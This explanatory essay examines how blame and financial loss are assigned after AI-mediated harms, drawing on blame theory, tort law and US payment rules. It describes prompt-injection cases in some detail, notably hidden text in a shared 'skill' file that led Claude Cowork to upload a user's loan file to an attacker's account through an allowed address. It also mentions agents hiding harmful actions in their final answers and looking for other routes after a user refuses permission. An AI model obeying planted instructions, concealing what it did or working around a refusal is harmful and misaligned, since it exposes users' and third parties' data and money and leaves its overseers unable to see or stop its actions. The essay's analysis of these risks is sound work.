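# Blaming users after AI-mediated harms such as prompt injection and scams

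## Who can be blamed, and what blame does

AI-mediated harm is harm that reaches a person through an AI system. An attacker may take over an AI agent, a program that acts for its user by sending messages, editing files or making payments. A chatbot may give false advice, or a fraudster may clone a relative's voice. Several people and companies usually had some part in the harm, but blame often falls on the person who clicked, trusted the answer, approved the action or broke the terms of use. Frequently that person also lost money.

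In an invented case, a bookkeeper named Ruth uses an AI assistant that can read and send her email, and she tells it to summarise her inbox. One message looks like an invoice, but its sender has added an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the folder of client records to an outside address. The assistant forwards the folder, which contains an old message from Paul, a baker, giving Ruth his banking password in plain text. The sender uses the password to take $100,000 from Paul's account. In January 2026, security researchers demonstrated a theft of files by similar means on Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic.

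The sender of the invoice is the attacker. Ruth is the user, the person who operates the AI system or on whose behalf it acts. The company that sells the assistant is the deployer, and the company that built the language model inside it is the developer. Often one company is both, but Microsoft's chatbot Bing, for example, ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). Ruth's email provider and Paul's bank are platforms, the services through which the harm travels. Paul is the victim.

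Paul may never have used an AI system. If the attacker had emptied Ruth's own account, she would have been both user and victim, as is normal when a chatbot misleads its user. In a voice-cloning scam, the fraudster is the user of the AI tool, and the victim is the person who pays the false ransom.

Whether Ruth deserves moral reproach is a separate question from whether, and to what degree, a court would find her at fault, and neither answer determines who bears the loss. The attacker deserves most of the reproach but will probably pay nothing, because nobody can find him. Paul bears his loss unless a court, a contract, an insurer or his bank shifts it to someone else. Contracts can shift losses away from users or onto them. According to *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft has protected customers of its Copilot assistant against copyright claims if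 they use it correctly, while the boilerplate terms of many AI tools can expose users to liability. Ordinary people also seem to separate blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected the developers to pay more.

### Prompt injection

Ruth asked only for a summary. She was the victim of a prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions planted in something it reads, as if the user had given them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists emails, calendar events, web pages and desktop notifications among the places where instructions can be planted, and they can also be inside images, video or audio.

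The weakness arises because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The deployer's standing instructions, Ruth's request and the poisoned invoice are all in that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that nothing a visitor types can count as a command. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no boundary between commands and data to enforce.

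In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan explain the same weakness using a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. The worker knows what customers may order and can ask the boss if in doubt. A language model receives the burger order and the demand for cash through the same channel, with no reliable way to tell who has the authority to ask for what.

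Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this into a theorem. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion table whatever the source, so the word "send" enters the model identically whether the deployer or an attacker wrote it. Imagine the best possible detector, which examines the model's internal numbers and guesses whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its error rate is

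½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ in their internal numbers, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). At 0 the detector does no better than a coin toss. At 0.98 it errs once in a hundred guesses, and only at exactly 1 does it never err. For the raw conversions some overlap is certain, because instructions and emails share words. Deeper in the model, where the numbers for each token also carry its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, on a plausible assumption. It does not rule out a very low failure rate.

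Failure rates have fallen a lot. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted July test results in which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since described its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on that benchmark. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. That rate is reassuring for Ruth alone but much less so for bookkeepers in general. If it held outside the laboratory, an attacker who sent the invoice to 10,000 of them would succeed about twenty times. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing about 6,000 failed attacks on one AI assistant, still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

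Blame depends as much on the safeguards around a model as on the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent. Without its protective layers, attacks on the model succeeded 3.7 percent of the time. With both layers on, one scanning incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocking dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The deployer decides whether a product has such layers and whether they are on by default.

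Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions may go ahead. David C recommends fixed rules of this kind and passes on the principle that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. An assistant built that way could still have summarised the invoice, but it could not have sent Ruth's files anywhere while doing so. The fact that nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection is a weak defence for a deployer who lets the model send files to unknown addresses unchecked.

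### The Path Model of Blame

The Path Model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how an observer gets from Paul's empty account to a verdict on Ruth. The observer notices that something has violated a norm and looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If there is one, the observer judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons, with self-defence lowering it and greed raising it. If not, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes both foreseeing the harm and being able to stop it. An agent who lacked either the obligation or the capacity is not blamed.

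The attacker is to blame because he acted on purpose and for money. Nobody else intended the harm, so their blame depends on whether they should and could have prevented it. As a bookkeeper, Ruth had an obligation to look after her clients' records, but it is doubtful that she could have prevented the harm. She could not see white text on a white background, though she could have declined to connect the client folder to the assistant. The deployer also had an obligation, because it sold a product for handling private mail, and it was far more able than Ruth to prevent the harm. Specialists have had a name for this attack since 2022, and a rule against sending files to new addresses would have stopped it. The developer could have used training to make the attack less likely to succeed. The email provider might have caught the hidden text, but whether it had a duty to look is debatable. Paul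 was careless to send a password by email, but he could hardly have foreseen that an AI system would pass it on.

Malle and colleagues reserve blame for agents who can understand norms and adjust their conduct to them. Many people still blame AI systems themselves, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

In Malle and colleagues' account, blame exists to regulate behaviour by pressing people to take the care they could have taken. Because blame can hurt the person who receives it, those who blame owe reasons that others can check. Blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm hurts that person without making the next harm less likely.

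Such mistakes are easy to make because a judgement of capacity depends on which alternative the observer thinks of. Malle and colleagues review a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident after the researchers drew attention to the seat belts, and another in which people who dwelt on what a rape victim could have done differently were more likely to think the assault preventable and to blame the victim. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, replied that some of the cases they study may be exceptions to standard models of blame. The Path Model starts from someone who violated a norm, and a victim need not have violated any. The same mistake is easy to make about Ruth, because anyone can picture her not connecting the folder, but few people know that rules like the one missing from the assistant's software exist.

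Victims also blame themselves. Malle and colleagues cite research on sexual assault and severe accidents in which victims often did so because they believed they could have prevented what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a related error that automation encourages. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

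One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft switched to a mode that lacked its usual stall protection. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. As the angle became extreme, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and the stall alarm stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the alarm started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

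French investigators listed the crew's actions among the causes, along with the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. Elish found this information in the second half of a typical news story. She also points to the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

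Ruth would be in a position close to the pilots' if her assistant had shown her a confirmation prompt asking her to approve the transfer before it went through, and she had clicked "yes" as she had to thirty harmless requests that morning. The deployer could then say that the product had worked as designed and that she had approved the transfer. Her position would be worse in one respect, because pilots at least train for the handover.

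Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician's fast typing triggered the fault, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already put the fault on the manufacturer. This pattern suggests that users are most exposed to blame when news of the harm breaks quickly and the record shows a moment when they could have stopped it. Such blame can also determine who bears the loss without a court, because Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

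### From fault to money

If Paul did sue under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, he would have to show that a defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his loss, and that the loss was foreseeable enough. These tests resemble the unintentional branch of the Path Model, and Malle and colleagues note that foreseeability is the basis of the legal concept of negligence. Paul could not sue the assistant, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues expect a developer and a deployer to divide liability between themselves by contract, so the two can be treated as one company here.

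In this example, which leaves out the attacker, whom nobody can find, a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the deployer, 20 percent on Ruth and 10 percent on Paul for emailing his password. How much of his $100,000 Paul receives depends on the rules of the state where he sues.

Comparative negligence reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault, so Paul, who was 10 percent at fault, receives $90,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, so Paul would receive nothing. Other rules govern how the defendants share what they owe. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own part. Under joint and several liability, Paul may collect the full $90,000 from any defendant he chooses, and the defendants then settle their shares between themselves.

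| Rules in force | Paul's entitlement | Most the deployer can owe Paul | Most Ruth can owe Paul | What Paul collects if Ruth has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $90,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects victims from defendants who cannot pay, at the expense of defendants who can. If the deployer went bankrupt, Ruth could owe $90,000 though she bears only a fifth of the fault. In a harsher example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1 percent of the fault owes $99,000 because a co-defendant with 98 percent has far less money.

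Many states have compromise rules with a fault threshold, usually 50 or 51 percent. In one version of joint and several liability, only a defendant with most of the fault can owe the whole sum, so the deployer could owe Paul $90,000 and Ruth no more than $20,000. In a modified form of comparative negligence, a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Under that rule, Paul would get $51,000 if a jury put 49 percent of the fault on him, but nothing at 50 percent.

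## Hidden instructions in a document: Claude Cowork, January 2026

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, as an early "research preview" for paying subscribers. The user connects a folder on their computer and sets a task, and Anthropic's model Claude reads, edits and creates files in the folder to carry it out. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a single document could make the agent send a user's files to a stranger. PromptArmor, a security firm, played both attacker and victim in the demonstration.

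### The attack

The user in the demonstration connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploads a document of the kind people share on online forums. It looks like a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a particular type of task, but its author has hidden instructions in it in tiny white text. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill. Claude reads the whole document and follows it, including the hidden instructions.

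The hidden instructions told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to the attacker. This should have been hard, because Anthropic ran Cowork's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one, and let it contact very few internet addresses. But one of those addresses was Anthropic's service for software developers, which Cowork needs to function. Customers of that service, including the attacker, can upload files to their own accounts. Claude used an access key that the attacker had put in the hidden text, so the file went to the attacker's account. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

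Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor ran this attack on Haiku, a small Claude model. In a separate test, PromptArmor used the same upload route to take customer records from Cowork running Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

The user had little chance of noticing. Uploading files found online is common, and PromptArmor points out that a web page or a connected service could also have carried the instructions, though the user could have been warier of a stranger's document. Cowork did list the command Claude ran, in a block the user could click to expand. To see anything wrong, the user would have had to understand the command and recognise that the key in it was not their own. The address was Anthropic's, which would have reassured them.

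Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic has described a real victim, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 post by the company's engineers, explains that when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### A weakness Anthropic already knew about

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same upload route in Claude's chat product and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, eleven weeks before Cowork's release. According to his own account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue that was out of scope. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that its process had gone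 wrong. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reversed its position after he published the attack.

Rehberger also suggested letting Claude's virtual machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic eventually built something very close to this. Its engineers write that they had treated the list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations, when permitting an address meant permitting everything a program could do there. They added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that rejects any request to Anthropic's service unless it carries the session's own credential, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic gives no date for the fix. On 16 January 2026, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company had confirmed plans to update the virtual machine.

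This history matters more for blame than the general difficulty of preventing prompt injection, because checking whose account receives a file is ordinary software engineering. Anthropic had a report that described the attack route and proposed a fix, and it released a product for non-programmers without closing that route. Under the Path Model, it had the obligation, the foresight and the means.

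The upload route was later found in the chat product too. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* describes how the firm Oasis Security combined that route with invisible instructions and a misleading link. When Oasis published its finding, Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw and was still working on the rest.

Other companies have handled such reports similarly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three companies' agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, and stole access keys from each. Anthropic rated the flaw in its own tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100. GitHub first dismissed his finding as a known issue, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None published a security advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software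 flaws that companies' scanning tools use. In July 2026 Willison (2026) described another attack on Claude that revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, so it paid nothing for the report, and then fixed the flaw.

The Next Web acknowledges that the industry has no settled procedure for these flaws, which come partly from the model's behaviour and seldom have a complete fix. Even so, a company can warn people who are running an old version. Users cannot guard against a weakness they haven't been told about, and few of them will see a change to a security considerations page, like the one Anthropic made in Guan's case. In the Cowork case, Anthropic's engineers did later publish a frank account of what had failed.

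### What Anthropic told users

*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the four tips that were on Anthropic's help page on launch day. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from Claude, to limit its browser extension to sites they trust, to be equally careful about extending its internet access, and to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

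In November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still included the tips about sensitive files and suspicious actions, in the same words. The list had grown to six, with new warnings about add-on tools and about letting Claude control the mouse and keyboard. The page now also explains prompt injection with an example much like Ruth's, in which an email contains instructions for Claude to transfer $1,000. It advises users to create a separate working folder and keep backups. It tells them not to expect to check every command and suggests watching instead for Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned, or a task growing beyond what they asked.

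That is better advice than "suspicious actions" alone, but it would have done little against the January attack, in which Claude opened a file in the folder the user had told it to analyse and contacted only Anthropic.

The page also changes quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic assured users that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode. By November Anthropic promised this only by default, and warned that it does not apply when Claude operates the computer's screen directly. A user who had read the page carefully in October would have been wrong about this protection a few weeks later.

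On the November page, Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does "on your behalf". Anthropic lists purchases and financial transactions, messages, data that Claude reads or changes, and tasks scheduled to run while the user is away. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the equivalent page for the browser extension, has almost the same clause.

How much this covers depends on the words "on your behalf". If a user tells Claude to buy a sofa and Claude buys it, the user should pay for it. But when Claude uploads the user's loan file on a thief's orders, it seems to be acting on the thief's behalf. The clause does not mention hijacked agents, and even on its broadest reading it could settle matters only between the user and Anthropic. Paul the baker never agreed to it, so it would not stop him from suing Ruth, Anthropic or both. Payment law largely determines whether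 a user must bear the loss when a hijacked agent makes a payment.

### Can users keep watch?

Willison thought it unfair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to look out for signs of prompt injection. He had made a similar complaint when OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" everything the agent did.

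PromptArmor agreed, and also objected that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) notes that the launch announcement also promoted Cowork for tidying downloads and building spreadsheets from data in a folder. Downloads folders often hold bank statements alongside documents from strangers. Anthropic's advice for the browser extension goes further, strongly advising against using it for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, or sites containing other people's personal information. A bookkeeper like Ruth could not follow that advice and still use the extension for her work.

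Willison complains that users lack the skill to do what Anthropic asks, while PromptArmor complains that they can do it only by giving up what Anthropic sold them. PromptArmor's complaint matters more in judging a particular user, because users can protect sensitive files, such as a loan estimate, by keeping them where Claude cannot open them. A user who connected a folder of tax records after reading a clear warning against it bears some responsibility for the loss, but less if the advertising showed people doing the same thing.

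Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, whom Apostol quotes, sees a gap in protection. People with strong technical skills know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connections, but Anthropic aimed Cowork at people who mostly don't know how to do this.

Anthropic also has a reasonable defense. It warned users at launch that attackers might plant instructions and that agent safety was still under development, and Willison credited it with honesty, since no company can guarantee that every attack will fail. It trains Claude to refuse planted instructions, scans incoming text for them, and lets users choose which folders Claude can open and whether to approve actions by hand. The virtual machine also limited the damage in January by restricting Claude to the connected folder.

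The company's engineers have since accepted much of Willison's argument. They write that a non-technical worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" the commands an agent runs, and that where approval needs expertise the typical user lacks, the boundary should be absolute and always on. The help page still advises users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions.

### The comparison with scams

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI instead compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access) and predicts that it will probably never be fully "solved". Its page for users, *Understanding prompt injections*, calls it "a type of social engineering attack".

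The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and people can learn to resist them, but prompt injection exploits the way language models process text, which only the companies can change. The Decoder is right about the user's position. A scammer deceives the person who loses the money, whereas the criminal in the Cowork attack deceived the software, and the user was not part of the exchange.

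OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) later drew a conclusion from the comparison that puts most of the work on companies. It describes an attack on ChatGPT through a plausible work email, which claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. The attack worked half the time in testing. The essay then compares the agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so a sensible employer caps refunds and flags likely fraud. By the same reasoning, whoever sets the agent's limits should plan for it to be fooled. Users set a few of those limits, by choosing a folder or an approval mode, but the deployer sets most of them and decides which ones users can change.

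In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking a colleague into running a ready-made prompt sent by email. Among its routine steps, the prompt included an instruction for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to read the machine's stored credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. They concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and send would have stopped the attack, and did not recommend more vigilance.

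### What a click on "yes" is worth

Cowork did not ask for approval in January, so the user never consented to the upload. If it had shown a confirmation prompt and the user had clicked "yes", the user could have been blamed as Ruth was. That click would count as consent only to the extent that the user could understand the request and refuse it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's engineers, who observed that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw, and that signs of this fatigue appeared within weeks.

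*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift among people who review code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for code from GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points for code from the agent Devin, but barely changed for two other agents. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval of three of the agents rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in the code. Approval of the fourth fell, but that result rests on only ten pairs of reviewer and agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. The study also notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a user refuses permission, so a refusal may not stop the task.

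*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study with 303 participants, provides the most direct evidence on whether people spot attacks. About three quarters said they checked an AI system's work. In the basic test, 8.6 percent noticed the risk when an agent misled them. In the medical task, which they rated the riskiest, participants noticed 7.3 percent of the attacks. Only 24 percent noticed the security disclaimer at the start. People may take less care in a study than with their own files, but the gap between how many said they checked and how few noticed the attacks makes "the user should have noticed" a poor argument in most cases.

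Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

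A user who deliberately turns off every check takes on some of the risk. That is harder to say of someone who kept the default settings, which in Cowork's browser panel include "Automatically approve". Some permission prompts also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code in which an attacker's code ran before the user consented to anything. In the clearest case, the code ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder.

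Informative approval prompts are hard to write because each step of an attack can be harmless on its own. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a conventional approval screen shows neither the history of the task nor the consequences of the action. In January, opening the loan estimate and contacting Anthropic were each allowed, but together they were a theft. A useful prompt would have read something like "Send this loan estimate to an account that is not yours?" But software that could detect that the account belonged to someone else could have blocked the upload, as Anthropic's does now.

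Confirmation prompts make more sense for facts that only the user knows, such as whether she means to pay a new supplier. If a prompt appears rarely and names the recipient and the amount, a user who approves it without reading deserves part of the blame. OpenAI has built a similar check that detects when ChatGPT is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

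Removing approval prompts without adding another safeguard doesn't solve the problem either. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a similar theft involving a Microsoft agent, which was possible because the agent could send emails and Teams messages without asking.

### How well the defences work

Anthropic has shifted much of the monitoring from people to software. Confining Claude Code to its workspace, with no network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84 percent. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. It stops about 83 percent of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands.

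Models were already becoming harder to hijack before Opus 5. The Decoder reported that targeted attacks succeeded more than 30 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, the strongest model in Cowork at its launch. On one benchmark, about 0.1 percent of single attempts succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.7, as did 5 to 6 percent of attackers who had a hundred tries and adapted as they went. Anthropic reported a success rate below 0.08 percent against its browser extension with Opus 4.8, in internal tests built from attacks known to work. The company cautions that these tests may not cover new kinds of attack.

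Attacks that read like normal correspondence are still hard for scanners to detect. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested scanners on pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. One scanner, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 at telling harmful emails from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether an agent should act on such an email depends on what the user has authorised it to do, which a scanner cannot determine from the email alone.

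The user may not find out afterwards either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. A user who trusted that answer would have no reason to open the log.

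Anthropic's checkpoint would now stop the January upload, however persuasive the hidden text was, because it checks only whose credential the request carries. It is a fixed rule of the kind David C recommends.

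## An agent sends money its user never meant to send

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. He wanted it to turn the money into $1 million by trading. Two days later, it tried to tip a stranger about $300 but instead sent him its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper.

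SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives the fullest account. Strangers had created a token named after the agent and put 5 percent of the supply in its wallet. The agent often sent a few of these tokens to people who asked it for help on the social network X. A user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, for treatment. The agent sent him more than 52 million tokens. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the agent put their value at about a quarter of a million dollars, while SolanaFloor puts it at $441,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

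The uncle's illness may have been invented, but the man had asked for only about $300, so the story does not explain the size of the payment. Pash traced the error to a crash that occurred when a software tool's name exceeded a character limit. The crash stopped the agent from saving its recent memory. After the restart it still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought a few for the tip, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* describes a simpler error, in which the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Neither account involves anyone hijacking the agent.

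Pash bore the loss, but the tokens had cost him nothing, and by the end of the weekend trading fees and publicity had reportedly raised the wallet's value above $300,000. He also accepted the blame, and the Path Model supports him because he was the user, he had assembled the agent himself, and a cap on the size of a tip would have prevented the transfer. He had earlier advised developers to shape an agent's motivations and avoid telling it what not to do.

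Most people who give an agent money will use a product someone else designed. Finder read the disclosures of five companies that offer trading agents to the public, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five make the customer bear the risk of the agent's investment decisions. Robinhood does keep the agent's money in a separate account, which limits how much the agent can lose. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage fails, does not cover trades the customer never intended. Bank customers in the United States have stronger rights, but it is unclear how far those rights cover payments made by an agent.

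### A hijacked transfer from a bank account

Suppose Ruth gives her AI assistant the login to her personal bank account so it can pay household bills. The assistant follows instructions hidden in an email and transfers $1,000 to an attacker nobody can find.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 governs electronic payments from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the detailed rules, known as Regulation E, with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without "actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, points out that the bank has to prove a disputed transfer was authorised.

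If the transfer was unauthorised, Ruth loses very little. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the federal rule in the eCFR, limits her share to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has her means of access. The bank bears the other $950. If she waits longer, her share can rise to $500, but only to cover later transfers that a prompt report would have stopped, so a single $1,000 transfer should still cost her no more than $50. If the attacker took another $1,000 a week later while she put off calling the bank, she could owe $500 of the $2,000. Once 60 days have passed since the bank sent a statement showing the first theft, she can owe the full amount of any further transfers made before she reports it.

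Ruth's carelessness does not change these amounts. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who writes a PIN on the debit card and still keeps the full protection. A jury applying comparative negligence might reduce Ruth's compensation because she ignored a warning about prompt injection, but her bank is not allowed to. A contract cannot take the protection away either, so a clause making users responsible for an agent's actions cannot by itself increase what she owes.

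### Did Ruth "furnish" her login?

This protection has an exception. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the person who made it with the means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The CFPB's official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If Ruth lends her brother her debit card for groceries and he buys a television, she is fully liable. If the law treats her assistant the same way, she loses $1,000 instead of $50.

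Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes that view and treats the question as largely settled. A user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is liable to the bank for the resulting payments unless the user had revoked permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. There is a sensible reason for such a rule, since Ruth chose the assistant and could disconnect it, while the bank received a valid login and may have had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

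Ruth could reply that software is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. This reply is weak if the assistant's maker holds her login, because the maker is an organisation and she arguably furnished the login to it. It is stronger if the software runs on her own computer and the maker never receives the login.

Her better argument is that the payment was a fraud. The CFPB explains in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a consumer who is tricked into handing over account details has not furnished them. It also treats a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal hacks a merchant's computers to get account details the consumer willingly gave the merchant, or hacks the consumer's phone and pays from its mobile wallet.

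The bank could answer that Ruth's attacker never had her login, and that the assistant made the transfer using access she had granted. The phone example weakens this answer because there, too, the criminal uses a payment tool that the consumer set up, and the CFPB does not blame the consumer for setting it up. Goodwin's reading is a better fit for an assistant that misjudges how much to pay than for one that follows a thief's orders.

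By this reasoning, Ruth would owe about $50 for the hijacked payment. But if her assistant had made a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's, with no thief involved, she could lose the whole sum. The Consumer Bankers Association considers both situations unsettled and asks what happens if a criminal compromises the agent. The CFPB wrote its answers on fraud in 2021, with human thieves and ordinary software in mind.

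Ruth could also have trouble proving what happened. The bank formally has the burden of proof, but it can show that the correct login was used and that Ruth had connected the assistant. She would then need evidence of the injection, which the assistant's log may not contain.

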